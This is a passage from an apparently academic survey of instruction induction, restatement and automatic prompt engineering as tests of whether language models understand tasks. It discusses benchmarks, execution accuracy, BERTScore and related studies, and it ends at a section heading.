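# Instruction Induction and Restatement as Tests of Whether a Language Model Has Understood a Task

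## Describing a task and doing it

Instruction induction is a test in which a language model sees a few worked examples of a task and has to write the instruction behind them. In restatement, a related test, the model puts a request into its own words. Both tests ask the model to state a task, which it also does when it reports a rule it follows. Researchers and users take a correct statement as a sign that the model has understood what to do. But a model may describe a task well and then fail at it, or carry out a task that it describes wrongly.

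### Prompts, demonstrations and instructions

A prompt is the text a user gives a model. It can contain a question, background, an instruction or worked examples. Each worked example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. Given several demonstrations and a new input, a large model will often produce the right output, even for a task its developers never specifically trained it on. Researchers call this in-context learning.

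In-context learning leaves the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fixed, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*. The model retains nothing from the demonstrations at the next call, so the user has to supply them again. The textbook also describes the method as brittle, since changing the wording or the examples can change the result. One prominent theory, which Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) extend in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. On this view, training gives the model a set of possible tasks, and each demonstration shifts probability towards the tasks that could have produced it.

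The other way to specify a task is to describe it. A model that follows instructions can act on "Rewrite this sentence in formal language" without any demonstrations. Developers give most current models extra training to do this, using written instructions and human judgements of the answers.

### One task, three tests

Turning informal sentences into formal ones is a small task that makes a good example. *Instruction Induction* (Honovich, Shaham and colleagues, 2022) uses it, with pairs such as "As soon as you can" and "At your earliest convenience", or "I can't stand his temper" and "I cannot tolerate his temper".

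To see whether a model can do the task from examples, the tester lists five such pairs, adds a sixth informal sentence and lets the model complete the pattern. The tester doesn't tell the model what the task is or ask the model to describe it.

To test whether a model can describe a task from examples, the tester puts the same kind of input-output pairs into a short story. In the story, a friend receives an instruction and five inputs, and writes an output for each input. The prompt then lists the pairs and ends where the instruction should appear. In Honovich and colleagues' example, the model completes the prompt with "translate the inputs into more formal language".

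The remaining test is to do the task from a description alone. The tester removes the demonstrations and gives the model an instruction, written by a person or a model, and a new informal sentence. The model that writes an instruction is the describer and the model that carries it out is the executor, though one model often does both. Honovich and colleagues used this test to score instructions. Their score, execution accuracy, is the share of held-out inputs (inputs not used to write or choose the instruction) that the executor gets right from the instruction alone.

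### Inferring an instruction and restating one

In instruction induction, the prompt only demonstrates the task, so the model has to find words to describe it. A restatement prompt already describes the task in words, so a model could pass by copying them or replacing a few with synonyms. For example, if a user asks for some sentences "in formal language, with the same meaning", a model needs only a few synonyms to reply correctly that the user wants the sentences "made more formal without changing what they say".

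A person or model can repeat an instruction accurately without being able to do the task. In *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) told people and models to answer X if a sentence contained a certain category of thing and Y otherwise, but blanked out the category's name. They then gave two demonstrations, one for each letter, which did not settle which category was meant. People and many of the models scored about 50 percent, the level of guessing, though any of them could have repeated the instruction without a mistake.

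The two tests also differ in the target rule that a correct answer must match. In induction, it is the rule that generated the demonstrations, which the tester knows. In restatement, it is the rule the user wants followed, which the request may express badly or leave partly open. A restatement can therefore match the request and still miss the target rule. A restatement is most informative to the user when it commits the model to something the request left unsaid, such as which of two readings the model will act on, because the restatement can then be wrong.

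A model can also take shortcuts in induction. Formal rewriting is a common exercise, so a model trained on many similar exercises might identify the task from one pair without using the other four.

### Why examples do not settle a rule

One demonstration from Honovich and colleagues has the input "The coffee is too hot" and the output "The, too, hot". The rule could be to list the words that contain the letter T, or to list the three-letter words. Nothing in the demonstration favours one over the other, so a describer that offers either has not reasoned badly. The two rules give different outputs on a new sentence such as "My dog ate it", where the first gives "ate, it" and the second gives "dog, ate". Other rules also fit the demonstration, such as "list the first, fourth and fifth words".

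More demonstrations help only if they distinguish between the candidate rules. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (2024) uses sets in which nearly every example fits two rules, such as adding a token (a unit of text) twice or doubling the number of tokens. Both rules turn two tokens into four, so no number of two-token examples can distinguish them. A single three-token example can, because the first rule gives five tokens and the second gives six.

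Tamkin and colleagues built a benchmark from examples that can fit more than one rule. If "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled Y, the label could depend on whether the subject is human or on whether the place is indoors. A labeled example about a bear in a museum would show which, and so would an instruction that names the feature. When people were given such an instruction, they scored perfectly on all but one of the six tasks.

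Philosophers discuss a more radical version of the problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) traces to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* and Saul Kripke's 1982 book on Wittgenstein. PhilPapers' *Kripkenstein on Meaning* summarises Kripke's example, a function called quaddition that gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below some bound and different results otherwise. If a speaker has only added numbers below that bound, every past use of "+" fits both functions. Kripke's sceptic then asks what fact could make it true that the speaker meant addition all along. For tests of language models, only the more modest point matters, that a finite list of cases is compatible with more than one rule.

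Testers therefore want demonstrations that are identifiable, meaning that they fit only one of the allowed rules. A tester has to fix the set of candidate rules first, because with no limit on the rules, some contrived alternative will always fit too. *Beyond Prediction* (Liu, Wan and Liu, 2026) uses such a fixed set. Each input is a list of seven or eight attributes, and each attribute is low, medium or high. A hidden rule sets conditions on up to four of the attributes. Depending on its family, the rule answers yes if all the conditions hold, if any one holds, or if at least a certain number hold. Two rules that give the same answer on every input count as one.

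Because the set of rules is finite, Liu and colleagues could count how many rival rules still fit the demonstrations. After five demonstrations, a common number in a prompt, the median count ranged from 82 to 41,537, depending on the family. It ranged from 2 to 660 after twelve and from 0 to 4 after thirty. With 100 demonstrations, 47 of their 48 test cases had a unique answer, and with 200 all of them did.

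They also derive a general bound. Let N be the number of distinct rules allowed and H the number of demonstrations, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no. Let δ be the share of inputs on which the target rule and its closest rival disagree, averaged over the two answers. The probability that at least one rival survives is then at most

(N − 1)(1 − δ)^H.

With 1,000 rivals, getting this bound below 5 percent takes 94 demonstrations if δ is 0.1 and 986 if δ is 0.01. The number of rivals matters far less than how rarely a demonstration rules out the closest one. Tong and colleagues reach a similar result through a Bayesian analysis, in which the probability of the wrong tasks falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations, at a rate that depends on the rival hardest to tell from the target.

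Tasks in ordinary language come with no such list of permitted rules, so Honovich and colleagues used people as a substitute. They showed annotators five demonstrations of each of their 24 tasks, and in all but one task at least four out of five annotators wrote a correct instruction. This shows that a human reader would usually infer the intended rule, even if the demonstrations are not identifiable in the strict sense, and it is reasonable to expect a model to do so too.

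### Why a statement is worth having

These tests need only a modest definition of "understanding", by which a model understands a task to the extent that its behaviour matches the target rule on new cases. Many people mean more than this, and they can accept every behavioural result and still deny that the model understands. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the word has no universally agreed, rigorous definition. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe researchers as starkly divided, with one side arguing that training on word prediction teaches the form of language but not its meaning. In a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

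*Understanding Understanding* (Leyton-Brown and Shoham, 2024) gives the formal definition closest to the working sense of understanding. It defines a subject as a set of questions, and understanding as a high enough average score (say 0.7) with a negligible rate of ridiculous answers (say below one in a thousand). In a purely behavioural test, the examiner cannot ask every question and has to sample. Even if no ridiculous answer turns up, it takes about 3,000 random questions to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a thousand.

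An understanding check treats a model's statement of a task as evidence about how the model will perform it. Reading one sentence takes much less time than testing the model on many inputs. "Rewrite the input in formal language" covers every informal sentence anyone might submit, and a person can judge it in seconds, before the model attempts the task. Leyton-Brown and Shoham make a version of this argument for explanations in general, saying that an answer with an explanation stands in for answers to many similar questions the examiner never asked.

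When a person defines a concept correctly, we can usually assume that they can also apply it. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason. People misunderstand a concept in only a few ways, and they do so consistently. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and also write the wrong poems. A small set of questions can therefore rule out every misunderstanding that people actually have, and asking for a definition is often enough. The same reasoning applies to language models if they misunderstand concepts in the same ways as people. If a model can define a concept perfectly and still make errors that no human who gave that definition would make, we can't infer from the definition that the model can apply the concept. Finding out whether models do this requires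 comparing what they state with how they perform.

### Four possible outcomes

Such a comparison has four possible results. Performance here means the model's outputs on held-out inputs, judged against the target rule.

| Statement | Performance | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The model has understood the task, in the working sense, and the statement was a fair guide to it |
| Right | Wrong | The model can produce the description but does not reliably act on it |
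| Wrong | Right | The model has picked up something that it cannot put into words, or does not |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model has missed the task, or has settled on a different rule |

Each of these interpretations is provisional. Even when a model both states and performs a task correctly, the two abilities may be largely unrelated. The model may have named a familiar task from memory and performed it by following the pattern of the demonstrations, in which case its statement and performance may not agree on a less familiar task.

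A model can describe a task correctly and then do it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues report that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme and then supplied words that did not rhyme. A model that fails this way may still understand what it described. Van Duijn and colleagues note that models can write a correct algorithm and then make mistakes when they execute it step by step, and that people who can explain long division also make mistakes when doing it.

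The reverse case, in which a model performs a task correctly but describes it wrongly, also has a human parallel. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) points out that people learn rules they cannot afterwards put into words. In the experiments of Honovich and colleagues, the model InstructGPT described the task of putting sentences into the passive as swapping the subject and object. Following that instruction turns "The authors supported the scientist" into a sentence with the opposite meaning. But good performance can also make a model seem to understand more than it does. Different rules give the same output for many inputs, so a model that had learned the wrong rule for the coffee example would score well on a test set with few sentences like "My dog ate it".

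The ambiguity of examples matters most when the model gets both the description and the task wrong. Suppose the target rule is "words containing T", but the model states "three-letter words" and then lists only three-letter words. It fails on both counts against the target rule. But its statement correctly described what it would do, so a user who read it could have corrected the misunderstanding before the work began.

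## Inferring an instruction from examples and testing it by use

To check whether a model has written a correct instruction, a person can read it, a program can compare it with one written by a person, or a model can try to follow it. Honovich and colleagues used all three methods in 2022, when they introduced instruction induction as a test. Their tasks are easy, and current models are far stronger than the ones they used. But researchers still score instructions by having a model follow them, and the errors that Honovich and colleagues found show how such a score can mislead.

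### Twenty-four simple tasks

Honovich and colleagues chose 24 tasks that a short instruction can describe. Some involve spelling, such as giving the first letter of a word. Others involve finding a plural, an antonym or a rhyme, adding two numbers, or translating into German, Spanish or French. Harder tasks include deciding which of two sentences describes the cause of the other, and rating the similarity of two sentences from 0 to 5. They left longer instructions, such as detailed guidelines for annotators, to future work, partly because five demonstrations might not be enough to determine them.

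Each task's examples are divided into an induce set and an execute set. The describer gets demonstrations only from the induce set, and the execute set supplies the held-out inputs, 100 of them for most tasks. Without this division, an instruction such as "write cats for cat and dogs for dog" could score well. The division is stricter in a few tasks. For example, when the task is to pick out the animals from a list of words, the two sets share no words, so an instruction that named particular animals would fail.

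Each prompt contains five demonstrations drawn at random from the induce set, and each task has 100 such prompts. Honovich and colleagues required a prompt about movie reviews to include at least two positive and two negative reviews, and a prompt about sentence similarity to include at least one pair rated 0 and one rated 5, so that the prompt covers both ends of the scale. They also removed phrases that gave the task away, such as "They all have", which often began the original answers when the task was to name what several objects have in common.

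The demonstrations appear inside the story about the friend. Honovich and colleagues showed people several possible prompts and kept the one those people found clearest. They then compared it with three alternatives, using five prompts for each of five tasks. One alternative called the friend Bob. The other two dropped the story and asked for the instruction, one before the demonstrations and one after. With every wording, the model always wrote a correct instruction for the first-letter task and never wrote one for passive sentences. For antonyms, the number of correct instructions ranged from none to three out of five, depending on the wording. Asking before the demonstrations gave the worst results, but five prompts per task are too few to rank the wordings with confidence.

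People also wrote instructions from the same prompts the model received. Honovich and colleagues collected ten instructions per task from one group of annotators, checked them by hand and kept the correct ones as reference instructions, which show what a correct answer looks like. A separate control group also wrote instructions, and these were all kept, right or wrong, so they show how well people do the model's task.

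### Comparing an instruction with human wording

Honovich and colleagues needed a measure that would recognise a paraphrase when they compared a model's instruction with the references. *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) had introduced one for machine translation and image captions. Older measures mostly count the words that two sentences share. If the reference is "people like foreign cars", two of these measures score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the latter has the right meaning.

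BERTScore uses a language model to turn each token into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The program then finds, for each token in the reference, the most similar token in the candidate sentence. The average of these similarities is the recall, R. Doing the same in the other direction, from candidate to reference, gives the precision, P. The final score combines them:

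F = 2PR / (P + R).

Even unrelated sentences get a fairly high F, so Zhang and colleagues also offer a rescaled version. They compute the average score b of a million randomly paired sentences and replace F with (F − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.8, a raw score of 0.9 would become 0.5, and a raw score of 0.78 would become −0.1. Some of the averages Honovich and colleagues report are negative, which suggests they used this version. They multiplied the scores by 100 and, for each instruction, kept the highest score against any reference, since there are many good ways to phrase a task.

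Two instructions can have very similar wording but describe different tasks. The benchmark includes "Extract the first letter of the input word" and "Extract the second letter of the input word". These would presumably get a high BERTScore against each other, but they give the same output only when a word's first two letters are the same, as in "eel".

### Measuring execution accuracy

Honovich and colleagues define a correct instruction as one that can guide people to the expected output. To measure execution accuracy, they let an executor trained to follow instructions stand in for people. For an instruction I, an executor M and N held-out inputs, the score is

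A(I, M) = (1/N) × [s(M(I, x₁), y₁) + … + s(M(I, x_N), y_N)].

Here M(I, x) is the executor's output for the input x, y is the correct output, and s is the task's scoring rule, which gives a score between 0 and 1. If the instruction is "Write the plural form of the given word" and the executor gets 90 of 100 nouns right, the execution accuracy is 90 percent.

The scoring rule depends on the task. For most tasks, the output must match the correct answer exactly, ignoring capitalization. When the answer is a list, the order doesn't matter. For translation, any of several dictionary translations is accepted. For rewriting a sentence in formal language, where no single answer is correct, the score depends on how many words the output shares with one reference answer.

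That last rule is lenient. One demonstration turns "I can't stand his temper" into "I cannot tolerate his temper". These five-word sentences share three words, so an executor that copied the informal one unchanged would score 0.6. The task of choosing the cause has a similar weakness. Each pair of sentences appears in the execute set in both orders, so an executor that always repeated the first sentence would be right half the time. Honovich and colleagues say lenient marking on these two tasks is the main reason even a useless instruction could come close to the human score.

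### The results of 2022

Honovich and colleagues tested eight OpenAI models. Four were versions of GPT-3, trained only to predict text, and four were versions of InstructGPT, which had extra training to follow instructions. The versions of each ranged in size from Ada, the smallest, to DaVinci, the largest. The names "GPT-3" and "InstructGPT" on their own refer to the DaVinci versions. The largest InstructGPT model was also the executor for every instruction, including those that people wrote.

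| Who wrote the instruction | BERTScore | Execution accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | −7.7 | 4.0 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 4.1 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci | 14.6 | 6.5 |
| InstructGPT Ada | 5.9 | 4.4 |
| InstructGPT Babbage | −0.5 | 3.8 |
| InstructGPT Curie | 10.7 | 8.8 |
| InstructGPT DaVinci | 44.4 | 43.6 |
| People (control group) | 60.0 | 66.4 |

InstructGPT reached about two thirds of the human execution accuracy and GPT-3 about a tenth. On 12 of the 24 tasks, InstructGPT scored at least three quarters as high as the control group. GPT-3 scored below 10 percent on 20 tasks. These are averages over 100 instructions per task, one for each prompt, and Honovich and colleagues didn't select the best ones. Later methods generate many candidate instructions and keep the one that scores highest.

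Only one of the eight models could do the task to any real extent. It was both very large and trained to follow instructions, and neither property was enough alone. Honovich and colleagues concluded that the ability emerges when a model has both. But one successful model is weak evidence for a general rule, and the researchers could not investigate where the ability came from because OpenAI had not published the details of the model's training.

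GPT-3 could do many of the tasks despite its low score. Given five demonstrations and a new input, it answered at least 80 percent of the inputs correctly on 12 of the 24 tasks, and InstructGPT did so on 15. GPT-3 could translate words and form plurals by continuing the pattern, but when asked for the instruction, it often wrote something like "The friend's output was:", which continues the story without describing the task.

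### How the executor changes the score

Honovich and colleagues read the instructions for five of the tasks and found several cases where the score gave the wrong impression.

For plurals, InstructGPT's most common instruction, at 24 percent of the total, was to add "s" to the end of each word. This works for "cat" but not for "life", and it leaves out irregular plurals. Yet the executor, told to add an "s" to "life", answered "lives". It often gave the correct plural despite the instruction's wording, presumably because it inferred the instruction's purpose. InstructGPT's score on plurals was therefore close to the human one, although the executor had supplied the part of the rule that the instruction left out.

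On the antonym task, InstructGPT wrote "Reverse the input" in 60 percent of cases and "Reverse the word" in another 11 percent. A charitable reader could take this to mean reversing the meaning, as the demonstrations do, but the executor reversed the letters. The input "won" should give "lost", but reversing its letters gives "now". The describer may have identified the task and worded it badly, or it may have identified it only vaguely. The score can't distinguish between these. InstructGPT got 83 percent of antonyms right when given five demonstrations, so it could pick up the task in some form.

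The strangest results came from the task of turning active sentences into passive ones. In 98 percent of cases, InstructGPT wrote an instruction to swap the subject and the object, which is at least partly right because the object of an active sentence becomes the subject of the passive one. GPT-3's instructions had nothing to do with the task. In about a quarter of cases it wrote "The friend wrote the following output:", which, for whatever reason, often led the executor to put the sentence into the passive. GPT-3's instructions had the higher execution accuracy, so anyone who looked only at the scores would have concluded that GPT-3 understood the passive better. Later researchers found many more instructions that work without describing the task at all.

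BERTScore has a different weakness, which is that it can reward empty instructions. GPT-3 often produced instructions such as "Write an output for every input", which sound like instructions and so share words and phrasing with the references. This raised their BERTScore. Execution accuracy is more demanding in this respect, and these instructions usually scored very low on it because they seldom helped the executor.

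The formula for execution accuracy contains both I and M, and these cases show why M can't be ignored. When the score is high, the executor may have followed a good instruction, repaired a poor one or responded to something irrelevant in the wording. When it is low, the instruction may be wrong or the executor may be unable to carry it out. Liu and colleagues avoid this ambiguity because their fixed set of rules lets them directly compare what a model recovers with the target rule.

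### Human instructions as a ceiling

The reference instructions help show whether a low score comes from the instruction or the executor. People have checked them, so they are unlikely to be at fault when the executor gets a wrong output. Their average score on a task is therefore a rough ceiling for any instruction on that task. If a model's instruction scores 30 percent and the references average 95, the model's instruction is probably bad. If the references average only 32, the model's instruction may be as good as a person's, and the executor may be unable to do the task.

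The control group's results suggest that the executor mattered a lot. Honovich and colleagues also checked this group's instructions by hand, and their results average 92 percent correct over the 24 tasks. Yet the same instructions had an execution accuracy of only 66.4 out of 100. Since so few of the instructions were wrong, most of the shortfall must come from the executor or the marking.

The synonym task shows how marking can limit the achievable score. A word usually has several synonyms, but the data list only one as correct. For "alleged" the listed answer is "supposed", so a model that answered only "claimed" would get no credit. Even with five demonstrations, InstructGPT scored just 12 percent on this task, although four out of five people described it correctly.

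The ceiling is only approximate, because on some tasks the control instructions scored higher than the verified references. Honovich and colleagues attribute this to variation in the executor. Two correct instructions can get different results because one suits the executor better. The test may also favour InstructGPT, because it was executing instructions it had written itself. Honovich and colleagues acknowledge this, but no other model they tried could follow instructions as well.

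### Inducing an instruction without answers

The 24 tasks are still in use. *GFlowPO* (2026), for example, tests a search method on them, with one small open model as describer and another as executor. Other researchers have moved on to harder tasks and changed what the describer gets to see. Demonstrations need correct outputs, and these can be expensive to collect. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *STRATEGY-INDUCT*, try to do without them. Their method needs only a few example questions and usually a short phrase that names the task. It has three steps:

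1. The model receives one example question x together with the phrase d, and writes a plan for answering it, without giving the answer. It repeats this for each question, which produces a set of strategies s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. The model receives all the questions and strategies together and writes a single instruction I for the whole task.
3. An executor receives I and a new question, and answers it.

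Chen and colleagues used three example questions in most of their experiments. One task is to decide which of two sentences is more sarcastic. In one example question, the first sentence is "Think of the poor man! What will he do without his job?" and the second replaces "job" with "yacht". According to the strategy for this question, losing a job is serious, whereas a yacht is a luxury, so concern about the yacht may be sarcastic. Another question compares scholarships of $50,000 and $50. The model then writes an instruction that doesn't mention yachts or scholarships. It lists general signs of sarcasm, such as irony and exaggeration, which the executor should look for in both sentences before choosing.

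This is a weaker kind of induction than the one in the 2022 benchmark, where a demonstration can show that an instruction is wrong because following it gives a different output. A question without an answer can't rule out an instruction this way, so the describer has to work out what a good answer would look like from the phrase, the question and its training. Sometimes the task is clear only from the phrase. For example, one question consists of four film titles and a list of four more to choose from, with the phrase "Similar Movie Recommendation".

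Chen and colleagues tested 18 models from 2024 and early 2025 on three datasets. Two are collections of difficult tasks, 23 in one and 24 in the other. In the third, the model must decode words in which every letter has moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, "fkrrvhg" decodes to "choosed". They ran one model, OpenAI's o3-mini, at three levels of reasoning effort, which made 20 settings per dataset and 60 comparisons in all.

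They compared Strategy-Induct with three other methods, making 60 comparisons with each. The simplest method gives the executor only the short phrase and a request to reason step by step. Strategy-Induct was more accurate in 50 comparisons, equal in three and less accurate in seven. In another method, the model chooses a new strategy for each question. Strategy-Induct was more accurate than this method in 52 comparisons and less accurate in eight. The most informative comparison is with Induct, which generates an instruction from the same questions but without the strategies. Strategy-Induct was more accurate in 44 comparisons, equal in three and less accurate in 13.

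The gains varied widely. On the 23-task collection, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 78.3 percent with the short phrase to 85.5 percent with the induced instruction. GPT-4o rose from 84.1 to 87.7 percent, but reached 87.9 with the simpler Induct method. On the other collection, o3-mini at its highest effort stayed at about 85 percent. In the letter-shifting task, Gemini 1.5 Pro improved from 30.4 to 57.6 percent, while GPT-4o mini fell from 77.4 to 66.6.

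Chen and colleagues use the sarcasm task as their main example of success. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 40 percent when it chose a strategy for each question and 76 percent with the induced instruction. However, the Induct method also scored 76 percent with the same model. A general instruction helped a lot here, and it made no difference whether the describer had written strategies beforehand. Each task also had only 25 test questions, so one question changes the score by four points.

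Some of the rival methods' losses had little to do with understanding. On the letter-shifting task, o3-mini at medium effort scored 97.4 percent with the short phrase but only 31.2 percent when it first had to choose a strategy. Chen and colleagues trace such drops to answers in the wrong format. The marking program took the answer from a specific place in the output, so it would not count a correctly decoded word that appeared elsewhere.

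The high starting scores also change how we should interpret execution accuracy here. In the 2022 benchmark, the input "cat" alone did not show whether the executor should pluralise it, translate it or spell it out, so accuracy depended almost entirely on the instruction. On these newer tasks, GPT-4o got 84 percent right when given only a phrase of a few words. If it reaches 88 percent with an induced instruction, we learn very little about the instruction until we subtract the starting score.

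Going from one example question to three raised accuracy in 19 of the 20 settings, but going from three to five had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues suggest that some models may be unable to condense five questions, each with a multi-step strategy, into one clear instruction.

### Changing the describer and the executor separately

If execution accuracy depends on both models, changing one while keeping the other fixed is one way to separate their contributions. Chen and colleagues did this on the 23-task collection by giving instructions written by one model to another.

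GPT-4o's accuracy as the executor was 3.5 points higher with its own instructions than with the short phrase, 4.6 points higher with instructions from Mistral Large 2, and 5.6 points higher with those from Gemini 2.0 Pro. The executor was the same each time, so the differences must come from the instructions. A model therefore doesn't always write the best instructions for itself, which weakens the worry that testing a model on its own instructions necessarily makes it look better than it is.

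The opposite test keeps the describer fixed and varies the executor. Instructions from GPT-4o raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 by 7.9 points for the smallest version, 5.3 for the middle one and 4.0 for the largest, so the smaller executors gained more. Instructions from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking improved two small Mistral models by more than eight points each but made Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite worse. Chen and colleagues think Flash Thinking's long, many-step procedures were too complex for Flash Lite to follow, for example when it had to track objects as they changed places.

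The same set of instructions can score well or badly depending on which model follows it. Testing with several models reduces this problem, because an instruction that helps many of them is less likely to score well only because of a quirk in one. In these experiments, the models that wrote the best instructions were generally also good at the tasks. Small models such as Llama 3.1 8B wrote instructions that sometimes lowered other models' accuracy.

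### Newer models and harder rules

A stronger executor should bring the ceiling closer to 100 percent, but won't remove it. *MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on mathematics problems that follow an unfamiliar transformation, giving them either a correct rule in words or only examples. GPT-4o mini answered 71.4 percent correctly from the rule alone and 47.3 percent from 512 examples without the rule. Most of the models likewise did better with the rule. GPT-5 was an exception, with 83.7 percent from the rule and 87.7 percent from the examples. Even this much stronger model failed on about one problem in six when given the correct rule, so a perfect describer would still have had an imperfect score.

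*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) scores the statement of a rule separately from its use. The test is a text game in which a warrior has to defeat a guardian. The model reads accounts of earlier adventures and must work out what each guardian requires. In one version, the guardian's class determines the weapon's size and its role determines the colour, so a guardian who is both a ranger and a berserker might require a colossal grey weapon. Other versions have exceptions, or rules about which extra steps to take and in what order. The accounts contain enough information to identify the rule, so missing information cannot explain a wrong statement.

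The researchers ask the model to describe the rule, and another model compares the description with the true rule, scoring it 0 if it is wrong, 1 if it is partly correct and 2 if it is correct. Two people also rated 99 of the descriptions, and the judge agreed with them about as closely as they agreed with each other. This method doesn't use an executor, so a vague description can't benefit from being interpreted generously, as "add s" did, unless the judge interprets it generously too.

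To score the use of the rule, Zheng and colleagues let the model play and count its attempts. An agent that simply tried every weapon would eventually win, so they multiply the success rate by a measure of efficiency. If trying everything would take n attempts and the model succeeds on attempt t, its efficiency is

(n/t − 1) / (n − 1).

A model has up to ten attempts. It scores 1 if it succeeds on the first, 0.44 on the second and 0 on the tenth. The accounts stay in the prompt throughout, so a model can do well in the game without putting the rule into words.

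The six models included GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Flash and four models with downloadable weights. People beat the strongest model by an average of 13 percent at playing the game and by 30 percent at stating the rule. Only seven people took part, so the exact margins are uncertain. Across all combinations of model and task, models that stated the rule better also tended to play better, but the rank correlation was a moderate 0.54, so the two scores can still diverge in many cases. Most of the models were small or mid-sized, so we can't infer from these results how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

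Descriptions of real work are harder still to test. *Inducing Task Models from Computer-Use Traces* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts with screenshots, clicks and keystrokes recorded while people use a computer. GPT-5.4 infers which tasks the person was doing and describes each one as a tree of goals and steps, including steps that repeat. GPT-5.5, acting as a judge, rated 74.9 percent of the steps accurate, compared with 30.3 percent for summaries made with an existing tool. Claude Sonnet 5, judging the same descriptions, gave 87.8 and 68.6 percent. The judges agreed on which was better but not on how good the summaries were, so a score from a model judge depends on the judge, much as execution accuracy depends on the executor.

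Jiang and colleagues also tested their descriptions by use. For each of 20 families of tasks, they induced a description from one successful demonstration and had GPT-5-mini turn it into reusable instructions. GPT-5-mini then tried other tasks from the same family. It succeeded on 8.57 percent of them without instructions and on 18.57 percent with the induced ones. With instructions from the best alternative source, it succeeded on 14.29 percent. With instructions written by human experts, it succeeded on only 10 percent, although these were rated highest for covering what the task required, at 93.59 percent.

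In this experiment, the induced instructions worked better than those written by human experts. The experts may have assumed knowledge or skill that GPT-5-mini lacked, while the induced instructions came from a demonstration that had worked. But the numbers are small. All four success rates are exact multiples of one seventieth, so if there were 70 test attempts, the experts' instructions led to seven successes, the best alternative to ten and the induced ones to thirteen.

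## Automatic prompt engineering

Honovich and colleagues averaged the scores of all the instructions a model wrote, but someone who only wants a prompt that works can generate many and keep the best. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, turned this idea into an algorithm, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), and many later methods use the same loop of proposing and testing. The loop finds better instructions, but a good instruction found this way is weaker evidence that the model understood the task, and its score tends to overstate how well it works.

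### How APE searches

Let f(I, x, y) be the score of the executor's answer to the input x when it follows the instruction I and the correct output is y. APE looks for

I* = argmax over I of E[f(I, x, y)],

which is the instruction with the highest expected score over all the inputs the task might contain. Nobody can try every possible sentence on every possible input, so APE approximates the answer in a few steps:

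1. The describer reads some demonstrations and writes a set of candidate instructions, 50 by default.
2. The executor tries every candidate on a small random subset of the training examples.
3. The program discards candidates with low scores and tests the rest on further examples, until only a few remain. It scores those on the whole training set.
4. As an option, the describer writes variations of the best candidates, and the program scores these too.
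5. The program returns the instruction with the highest score.

Zhou and colleagues generate candidate instructions in two ways. Forward generation uses the 2022 benchmark's story about the friend, which puts the instruction at the end because most models write from left to right. Reverse generation uses a model that can fill a gap in the middle of a text, so the instruction can come first, where instructions usually appear. The prompt begins "I instructed my friend to", leaves a gap and then lists the demonstrations. The tester can also move the gap to suit the task.

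Zhou and colleagues also compared two scores for instructions, execution accuracy and the logarithm of the probability that the executor assigns to the correct answer. The log-probability can distinguish between two bad instructions. Suppose the correct answer is "lost", and the executor gives it a probability of 0.3 under one instruction and 0.01 under another. If its output is wrong both times, execution accuracy is 0 for both, but the log-probabilities are −1.2 and −4.6. They expected this finer signal to help the search, but across the 24 tasks, execution accuracy better predicted performance on test inputs, and they made it the default.

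The filtering step saves money by reducing the number of calls to the executor. Testing 50 candidates on 100 examples takes 5,000 calls, while testing all 50 on ten examples and only the best ten on the other 90 takes 1,400.

### What the search found in 2022

When InstructGPT executed the instructions, APE's did at least as well as human ones on all 24 induction tasks. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results, was 0.810 for APE's instructions and 0.749 for the human ones. The human instructions were the verified references, so they were correct, but only APE's had been selected for how well InstructGPT responded to them.

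Zhou and colleagues then tested APE on 21 harder tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is expert performance, APE's instructions scored higher than the default human prompts on 13 tasks, the same on four and lower on four. Switching from the human prompt to APE's instruction raised the score for counting objects from 2 to 44 but lowered the score for detecting logical fallacies from 24 to 12.

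On six of the induction tasks, accuracy rose as the number of candidate instructions grew from 4 to 128, but the gains shrank, and APE matched the human instructions at about 64 candidates. Writing variations of the best candidates improved the average candidate for about three rounds, but the top instruction tended to stay the same, so Zhou and colleagues left this step out by default.

On the antonym task, InstructGPT had usually given the ambiguous instruction "Reverse the input". APE's best instruction was "to write the opposite of the word given", which scored 83 percent, as high as with five demonstrations. Selection thus found a correct description that the model could evidently write but usually didn't.

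Picking the best of many induced instructions makes it harder to use the result as a test of understanding. A model that gives a single, correct account of a task deserves the credit for it, but if it gives 50 accounts and a program picks the one that produces correct answers, much of the credit belongs to the examples used for scoring. Zhou and colleagues found that even small models, which seldom write a good instruction, produce some good ones in a large enough sample. A user who sees only the selected instruction can't tell whether the model wrote it once or forty times out of 50.

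### Why the winning score is too high

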